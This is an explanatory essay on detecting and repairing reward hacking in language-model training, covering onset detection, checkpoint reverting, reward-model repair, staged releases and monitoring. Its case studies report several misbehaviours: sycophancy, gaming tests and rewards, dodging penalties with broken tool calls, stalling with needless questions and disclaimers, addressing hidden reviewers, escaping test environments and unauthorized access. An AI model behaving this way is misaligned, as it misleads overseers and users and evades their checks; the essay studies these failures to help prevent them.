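The same study tested whether an AI agent could do this work. The researchers planted a known bias in each of six runs so they could calculate when hacking began. They defined the reference onset as the first step at which both the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of top-scoring responses containing the habit the bias rewarded had crossed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset, with the earliest and latest as a range. The agent saw the prompts, responses, proxy scores and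 rubrics, but not the clean scores or the planted bias.

| Task and rewarded habit | Reference onset | Range | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions, polite closings | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Health questions, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Following instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Following instructions, a fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Health questions, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
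| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

Four of the answers fell within the range, and the other two were early by five or six steps. A search cost about five cents. A simpler monitor read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and detected nothing in three of the six runs. It judged each step separately, which makes it hard to notice a change such as polite closings spreading to nearly every response, because each response looks fine by itself.

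In its successful searches, the agent sampled checkpoints across the whole run and picked out a habit that had become more common. It measured the habit at a few steps to find the range where it rose, then checked more steps within that range. Three searches that the researchers describe in detail gave onsets of 91, 115 and 480, against reference onsets of 91, 116 and 478.

A fourth search, by an agent running on a different language model, reported an onset at step 631, the end of the run, when the reference onset was step 116. The agent had compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It correctly recognized the hacking, but reported the step where it was most obvious rather than where it started. A team that reverted to just before step 631 would have kept about 500 steps of hacking.

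The researchers therefore ask for three pieces of evidence: early checkpoints where the habit is rare, a stretch where it rises sharply, and later checkpoints where it persists and still earns reward. People can supply this evidence too. Five of the researchers graded 120 responses for the planted habits without knowing which training step each came from, and pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. But these were mostly habits of wording or layout, and a policy that has learned to make false claims sound convincing would be harder to catch this way.

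### Why the last passing checkpoint may already be faulty

An exploit can spread for a long time before a check detects it, so the last checkpoint that passed its checks may already have the exploit. In the study's runs, even the lowest threshold for onset required about 16% of all responses to earn the planted bonus. The fixed format spread so gradually that the agent's answer was 82 steps later than the reference onset, though still within the range.

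Suppose the odds that a response contains a certain trick double every 50 steps, and that the reward model misranks every pair in which only one response has the trick but ranks 74% of other pairs correctly.

| Step | Share of responses with the trick | Expected cases in 1,000 responses | Accuracy on fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 74% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 4 | 73% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 15 | 72% |
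| 400 | 5.9% | 59 | 66% |
| 500 | 20% | 200 | 50% |
| 600 | 50% | 500 | 37% |

With 100 fresh pairs per check, the drop at step 300 is only half a standard error, so that checkpoint would almost certainly pass, even though the trick is already about 60 times as common as in the starting model. If training resumed from there with the same reward model, half of the responses would contain the trick again after another 300 steps. Counting the trick directly in 1,000 responses from each checkpoint would support reverting to step 200 or earlier.

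Some exploits start so early that very little of the run can be kept. In the six runs with planted biases, hacking tended to start earlier when the rewarded habit was at least as common in good responses as in bad ones during the first 60 steps. In that case, training that improved the answers also spread the habit. The three habits closest to this pattern took hold between steps 68 and 116, while the two that were much more common in bad responses took hold only after step 450. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to check the earliest checkpoints too.

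Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original policy in each round of RLHF was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Other ways of starting a round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A late checkpoint is therefore worth keeping only if there is good evidence that it is not overoptimized.

Engineers can restart training from a cleaner checkpoint without withdrawing the incumbent. The incumbent can stay in use if raters still prefer it to every earlier checkpoint, even though its outputs show a little of the trick.

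### What to restore besides the weights

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, built reverting into training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about court cases. The main reward, based on measures such as accuracy on the legal tasks, applied throughout. They also used six extra rewards, one at a time, for things like citing laws in the right format or citing only laws that exist. Programs calculated most of the extra rewards, and a language model judged the others.

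Every 100 steps, the system tested the policy on held-out cases. If the best score had risen by less than 0.05 points on a 100-point scale over the last four tests, the system permanently switched off the current extra reward and restored the best checkpoint from the period when that reward was active. It restored the weights, the optimizer state, the learning-rate schedule and the step count, then turned on the next extra reward.

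The optimizer state matters because common optimizers such as AdamW use running averages of recent gradients to set the direction of each update. If engineers load old weights but keep the current averages, the first few updates still push the policy towards the exploit. With common settings, the gradient average loses about two thirds of its old content within ten updates. AdamW also averages the squared gradients to set the size of each update, and that average takes about 700 updates to lose half of its old content.

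The step count usually determines the learning rate. If the rate falls steadily to zero over 1,000 steps, it is 60% of its starting value at step 400 and 30% at step 700. A team that reverts from step 700 to step 400 without restoring the schedule will resume training at half the intended rate.

Engineers also need a record of which reward model was used to train the checkpoint, how strong the KL penalty was, and which reference model the penalty used. Without the old reward model, they can't reproduce the failure or show that a new one fixes it. Some records should stay unchanged when engineers revert to an earlier checkpoint. Hu and colleagues keep a separate count of every step run, including discarded ones, to show how much training the run actually took. The list of canary items already used for repairs should also be kept.

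Whether restoring helped is less certain. These are average scores on a benchmark of Chinese legal cases, out of 100:

| Reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.67 |
| Main reward only | 76.84 |
| Main reward and all extra rewards together | 76.71 |
| Extra rewards one at a time, without restoring checkpoints | 77.18 |
| Extra rewards one at a time, restoring the best checkpoint | 77.86 |

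Restoring checkpoints added 0.68 points, more than half of the total gain from reinforcement learning. But in a separate experiment without the earlier fine-tuning, changing only the order of the extra rewards moved the score by up to 0.64 points, so a good part of the gain from restoring could be chance. The version with restoring may also have trained for longer, which could explain some of the improvement. Each revert discards up to 400 steps that the system then repeats, so six reverts could add 2,400 steps to a planned 3,000.

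### Why the reward has to change

Another experiment by Hu and colleagues shows more clearly why the system switches off a reward after reverting. One of the extra rewards was the share of a response's citations that referred to real laws. A response with two real citations and one invented one would score 67%. Repeating a real citation nine more times would raise the score to 92% without removing the invented one.

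The policy learned to do this when the reward stayed on throughout training. Citations per response rose from 3.2 to 12.5 and the reward rose from 0.54 to 0.93, but the score for applying the right laws rose only from 66.7 to 66.9. When the system could switch the reward off, the policy averaged only 4.3 citations per response, and that score reached 68.1.

Reverting alone would have left the incentive to repeat citations in place. It would also leave the flaws of a learned reward model in place. A different random seed may delay the exploit, but training will tend to find it again as long as the reward model scores it too highly. Engineers can switch off a faulty extra reward, but they have to repair a learned reward model when it is the main reward.

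### Repairing the reward model

**Labelling new responses.** The most direct repair is to have people compare responses from the failing policy, then retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons. Of these repairs, only this one adds information about what people think of the new responses. In the earlier example, where the score peaked at 1.48 standard deviations, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that one round of retraining halfway would raise the score at the same KL divergence to about 2.5. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first one was near the starting model. Later rounds bring smaller gains.

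**Reweighting old comparisons.** Ackermann and colleagues repair the reward model without new labels, by a method they call off-policy corrected reward modeling. It retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be relatively likely to write. Write p(y) for the current policy's probability of a response y, and q(y) for the starting model's. A comparison between responses y and z then gets the weight

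w = p(y)p(z) / (q(y)q(z))

If the policy has become three times as likely to write each response in a pair, that pair counts nine times as much. In theory, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs from the current policy. But a few pairs can get very large weights, so the researchers made the weights much more even.

They tested this on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model supplied both the labels and the final judgments. Ordinary PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries. Retraining the reward model once during the run raised this to 71.4%, and retraining it twice raised it to 73.6%, with the same total policy training as PPO. In a single longer run, the win rate levelled off at about 75% after four retrainings. Two retrainings lengthened the run from 549 to 653 minutes, a small addition compared with the work of collecting new labels.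 Gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four points.

However, much of the improvement may have come from another change. Each time they retrained the reward model, the researchers also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They tested the changes separately in one run each:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset optimizer and value function | 60.0% |
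| PPO with a new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

A new KL reference alone gave 7.9 of the 9 points that the full method gained with one retraining, partly because the weights were evened out so much that the reweighting was very mild. With the settings used for the language models, no comparison could count for more than about 1.002 times its normal weight, and a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still kept 90% of its weight. These results are therefore only weak evidence that reweighting can correct a serious exploit.

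Reweighting also can't teach a reward model about something the old data lacks. If 1% of the starting model's responses contain a trick, about 990 of 50,000 comparisons will pair a response that contains it with one that doesn't. At 0.01%, only about 10 will. If engineers respond to a failure by choosing a new KL reference, and that checkpoint already produces the trick, the penalty will no longer pull the policy away from the trick.

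Ackermann and colleagues reset the optimizer when they change the reward model, whereas Hu and colleagues restore it. Both choices make sense, because old gradient averages are useful if the reward stays mostly the same, as it did in the legal training, but much less useful with a new reward model. PPO also uses a value function, a model that predicts the expected reward, and its old predictions no longer fit once the reward model changes. After each reset, the new value function was inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 training samples. Engineers could train it for a while before updating the policy.

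**Adapting to unlabelled responses.** *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes a method called DIAL. It gives the reward model a second output, called a critic, which learns to tell the old responses from the policy's current ones. Training then changes the reward model's internal representations to make the two sets harder to distinguish, while the model keeps learning from the old comparisons. This is intended to stop the reward model from relying on features that differ between the two sets, so that it applies what it learned about quality to both.

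In DIAL's reinforcement learning test, a 2-billion-parameter policy learned when to refuse 227 borderline requests, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes through the prompts, DIAL adapted the reward model to one new response per prompt. The policy improved faster than with a frozen reward model and, averaged over three runs, did better on held-out prompts. The paper reports these results only as curves. DIAL's published accuracy gains, such as a rise from 84.5% to 92.0% on a safety dataset with ten labelled examples, come from tests without a changing policy.

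If padding is the main difference between old and new responses, making them look alike to the reward model may teach it to ignore padding, which would remove the exploit. But if the new responses are better, this may hide the improvement. Wu and Choudhury warn that the model can also match the wrong things. It might, for example, represent padded new responses in the same way as thorough old ones. A test on labelled fresh pairs is needed to tell which has happened.

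New labels are the safest repair for a known exploit. Reweighting needs few resources, so engineers can try it while people are labelling, and DIAL is worth considering when labels are very scarce. After any of these repairs, the new reward model still has to pass its own promotion gate.

### An illustrative incident

In this invented example, a team plans to train for 1,000 steps against a frozen reward model and uses 100 fresh pairs at every check. Accuracy started at 75%. At step 600, with the checkpoint from step 400 as the incumbent, the CUSUM total passes the lower alarm level and the team pauses the run.

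The anchor scores match the stored ones, and labellers agree with the original anchor labels as often as before. On 500 fresh pairs, the reward model's accuracy is 66%, about four standard errors below the baseline. The proxy score is the highest yet, but raters prefer the new checkpoint to the incumbent in only 129 of 300 comparisons. Together, these results suggest that the policy is exploiting the reward model.

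Someone reads 60 misranked pairs and notices that many of the overrated responses end by assuring the user that the answer is complete and carefully checked. A short script counts these assurances in 1,000 responses from each of several checkpoints:

| Step | 0 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with the assurance | 2 | 3 | 12 | 48 | 310 |

The team decides to restart training from step 200. The incumbent stays in use because raters still prefer it to the earlier checkpoints.

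People then label 1,600 pairs of responses written between steps 200 and 600. The team adds 1,200 to the old training data and holds back 400 for testing. The old and retrained reward models disagree on 90 of the 400, and the retrained one is right on 65 of these, so its accuracy on the test pairs is ten points higher. Its accuracy on the anchor pairs falls by one point, within the limit of two. The team also tests both models on 100 pairs of responses that differ only in whether they include the assurance. The old model prefers the response with the assurance in 88 pairs, compared with 24 for the retrained model.

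Before restarting, the team checks that the restored policy gives the same canary results as it did at step 200, apart from small differences due to software. It restores the learning-rate schedule and step count, resets the optimizer and value function, and rescales the new reward model's scores to match the old ones. The KL reference remains the starting model. CUSUM restarts from zero, with a new baseline measured on 500 pairs.

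The first 200 steps are a trial. A shorter one would prove little, because the assurance needed 200 steps to rise from 3 cases to 48 under the old reward model. Training continues past step 400 only if three conditions hold:

- Fewer than 10 in 1,000 responses contain the assurance. If the true rate were still 3 in 1,000, the count would reach 10 only about one time in a thousand.
- Raters prefer the new policy to the one from step 200.
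- Nobody who reads a sample of responses finds a new exploit.

The team also decides in advance when to give up. The remaining 800 steps cost $16,000 and another repair would cost about $4,000, while a successful run is worth $50,000, so a second attempt would need at least a 40% chance of success to be worthwhile. If an exploit appears after the first repair, either it is the same one and the repair has failed, or it is a different one and the reward model probably has more faults of this kind. The team judges that either result would lower its chance of success to about 30%, so it would end the run and keep the incumbent.

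## Testing a new checkpoint on live users

The promotion gate tests a checkpoint only with prompts and raters that engineers chose. Users make requests nobody anticipated, hold longer conversations and act on the answers. A staged release, like a web service's canary release, lets engineers compare the new checkpoint with the current one on a small share of users before widening or withdrawing it.

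The first users can be the developer's own staff. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the most concerning behaviour in early versions appeared when staff used the model for complex work rather than in the evaluation suite. Anthropic then added training environments that penalized actions such as escalating access rights. These environments did not copy the settings where staff had seen the behaviour, so any later improvement in those settings would have to come from the model generalizing.

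### How a staged release works

A program should assign users at random and keep each user on one version for the whole test. Volunteers make a poor test group because they tend to be enthusiasts. Switching versions between messages makes the comparison less reliable, since a user annoyed by one version may complain while using the other. Both versions have to run at the same time because people ask for different things on Monday morning than on Saturday night.

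Engineers then compare how the two groups respond. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's live comparisons, or A/B tests, use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, looks for consistent changes across several measures. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that these tests catch answers that look correct to an automated grader but feel worse to the developer using them. For its router, a program that decides which model handles a request, Cursor discarded weak candidates on a held-out test set before testing the rest on live traffic.

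Live effects are often small, so the groups have to be large. Suppose 10% of conversations contain a complaint and the candidate lowers that to 9.7%. By the formula used earlier for fresh pairs, each group needs about 122,000 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If each user contributes ten conversations, and complaints from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 232,000. Few teams could pay for that many human labels, but a popular product can collect that many conversations quickly.

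The large sample also contains rare failures. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations should occur about ten times in 100,000, while a canary check of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing it entirely. Someone still has to find those ten cases, either by giving users an easy way to report them or by running a program that searches for them.

How long to wait depends on how slowly the harm appears. Cursor's users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour, but bad personal advice may take weeks to do damage. For a general product, a full week is a sensible minimum, even if an afternoon provides enough conversations, because it covers both working days and a weekend.

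Engineers should write down the withdrawal condition before the release begins. With 50,000 independent conversations per group and a complaint rate near 10%, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 0.19 percentage points. If the rule is to withdraw the candidate when complaints rise by 0.5 percentage points, the threshold is about 2.6 standard errors. Engineers who check every hour need a stricter threshold or a test that stays valid under repeated checking, such as the betting test in PACE. A single serious harm, such as the model encouraging a user to self-harm, should be enough to pause the release without a statistical test.

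A release to a small share of users can still reach many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, so a release to 1% of them would have reached five million.

### When the live measure is also the reward

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't fix a poor metric. If training rewarded thumbs-up ratings, an A/B test that counts them mostly checks whether training raised them.

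Suppose users approve of 60% of frank answers and 70% of flattering ones. Frank answers contain sound advice 80% of the time, and flattering answers 60%. Training on the ratings makes flattery more common:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 10% | 50% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | 61% | 65% |
| Answers with sound advice | 78% | 70% |

With 50,000 ratings per group, the candidate's four-point lead in approval is about 13 standard errors, so the candidate easily passes the test. In the same way, an exploit passes a withheld reward model that shares the training reward model's blind spots.

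Adding more live measures helps only if flattery doesn't raise them too. Ratings and side-by-side preferences reflect first impressions, and users who enjoy being agreed with may also come back more often. A better check would be to give reviewers time to verify the facts in a sample of the advice before judging it, or to ask users some weeks later how the advice turned out.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

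The update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data.

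Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's total reward by 0.06 points, and two changes each raise the reward for flattery by 0.04 points. With either change alone, flattery still lowers the total by 0.02 points, but with both it raises the total by 0.02, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more common. Testing the changes separately can't rule out this outcome, so the combined model needs its own full set of checks.

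The combined model did go through a review, with these results:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some felt that it was slightly off |
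| Sycophancy evaluation | — | None in the deployment process |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the deployment process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good numbers, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

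OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults across the service.

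A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have stopped the update, since the candidate had already passed a small live test and would probably have kept passing on the same measures. A few dozen test items on flattery would have had a better chance of stopping it, if failing them could block a launch. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible and consistent with how reward signals combine, but its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

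OpenAI promised that problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned better offline evaluations and A/B tests, an optional early trial for some versions, and fuller announcements of small updates. Its first statement had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That promise bears most directly on the reward, but it is hard to keep in a fast training loop because evidence of long-term satisfaction arrives late.

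### Another faulty reward, found in live use

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described how the company traced a much less harmful habit. Users had complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI looked into the model's verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

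The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the source. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage the playful style gave higher scores to answers with creature words. During training, the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and some of the model's own outputs ended up in later training data.

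OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When staff noticed the same habit in Codex, the company's coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt. As with GPT-4o, this changed what users saw without changing the model's weights.

About four months passed between the first count and the personality's retirement. The mentions of goblins did little harm in that time, but a more serious fault could have reached the next model the same way. An alarm from live use therefore has to reach the people preparing the next training run as well as those running the product. Counting odd habits early also helps, since a simple word count revealed this one in November.

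### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor uses live user interactions to train Composer, its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. The system collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. Engineers then run evaluations on the new checkpoint, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from the company's own coding sessions. If they find no significant regression, they release it.

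The short cycle lets the policy learn almost entirely from its own recent responses. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of overoptimization. Live users supply something like fresh pairs all day, although their reactions are much noisier than a careful comparison.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes evaluations designed to match what users will see. Each one runs on a fixed copy of the production system, so that a change in the surrounding software isn't mistaken for a change in the model. The team also has separate tests for behaviour, including how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when it should only answer a question.

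In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and response latency fell by 10.3%. The latency figure must be a relative change, so the other two probably are too. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The drop in latency also complicates the comparison, because users may complain less when answers arrive sooner.

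With up to 33 releases a week, losses small enough to pass each gate could add up within days. Engineers could detect such a decline by keeping a small group of users on a checkpoint from several weeks earlier. They could also use that group to measure effects that take longer than five hours to appear.

### How Composer exploited its reward

The first exploit involved broken tool calls. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the negative reward. If success earns +1 and failure −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Since discarding an example doesn't reward the broken call, the habit probably spread because training kept making real attempts at hard tasks less likely.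 Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In a second, subtler exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them, and the rate of editing would have dropped sharply if the engineers hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

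Needless questions can raise the share of edits that users keep. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and users keep 90% of the edits on easy requests and 50% on hard ones. If the policy edits on every request, users keep 82 of 100 edits. If it asks a question instead on ten of the hard requests, users keep 77 of 90 edits, or 86%, but they have five fewer useful edits. Counting kept edits per request avoids this error, as does tracking how often the policy edits.

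### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a policy more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward calculation may contain a fault. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulated task, where it earns a higher score, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". Each attempted exploit then helps reveal a fault, much as a bug report would.

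This argument is persuasive for failures that users can see. Code that doesn't run annoys the person who asked for it, whatever the reward function records. But as Jackson and colleagues say, the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. Both of Composer's exploits arose because it didn't, and the engineers caught the one involving clarifying questions through monitoring.

The GPT-4o update is a harder test of Cursor's argument, because users in the A/B test liked the model that was misleading them, and flattered users have no reason to press thumbs-down. But users did help expose the problem within days of the full release, when OpenAI looked at a wider range of feedback than the A/B test had covered. So Cursor's argument partly holds. Users can reveal a fault that offline tests miss, provided engineers read what users write and don't rely only on the signals that feed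 the reward.

Coding probably suits live training better than personal advice does, since a developer can run the program to see whether it works. But some faults, such as security holes, may go unnoticed for months, and until someone finds them, a measure of whether the edit persists will count the faulty edit as a success.

Live users also can't expose cheating in training tasks that they never see. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase. In one, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools.

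### Training runs that developers reverted or paused

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because of reward hacking, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint from before this behaviour began and changed the training environments to keep the model from learning it again.

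This follows the order recommended for a faulty reward model, which is to revert and then remove the incentive. But the rewards here came from training environments rather than a reward model, and Anthropic gives neither the threshold that triggered the decision nor a comparison with a run that continued. The case is good evidence that a leading developer considers it worthwhile to discard three days of training, but another team can't use it to decide where to set its own stopping rule.

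An experiment by Anthropic suggests why a developer might accept that drawback. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tampered with its own reward function, broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The model had misbehaved less before this training. The experiment concentrated the faulty environments on purpose, so it doesn't show how much damage three ordinary days would have done.

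Monitoring has limits too. In a test described in the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic's training monitors detected about 90% of known reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe. One that they didn't detect reliably was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grading model accepted it, which is the kind of exploit to expect with a learned reward. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, leaving flawed environments in training.

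By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and it reinstated each one only once it was fixed.

Later that year, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for similar reasons. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold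 on August 18. Neither company paused because true quality had dropped during a run, so these pauses offer little guidance on when to revert a policy.

OpenAI published one detail that resembles a stopping rule. If its monitors identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the model outputs it covers. Pausing by default makes sense for a possible break-in, which can do serious harm in minutes. A fall in accuracy on fresh pairs does harm more slowly, and a team can't collect 500 new labels in 30 minutes, so applying the same rule would mean pausing for nearly every alarm.
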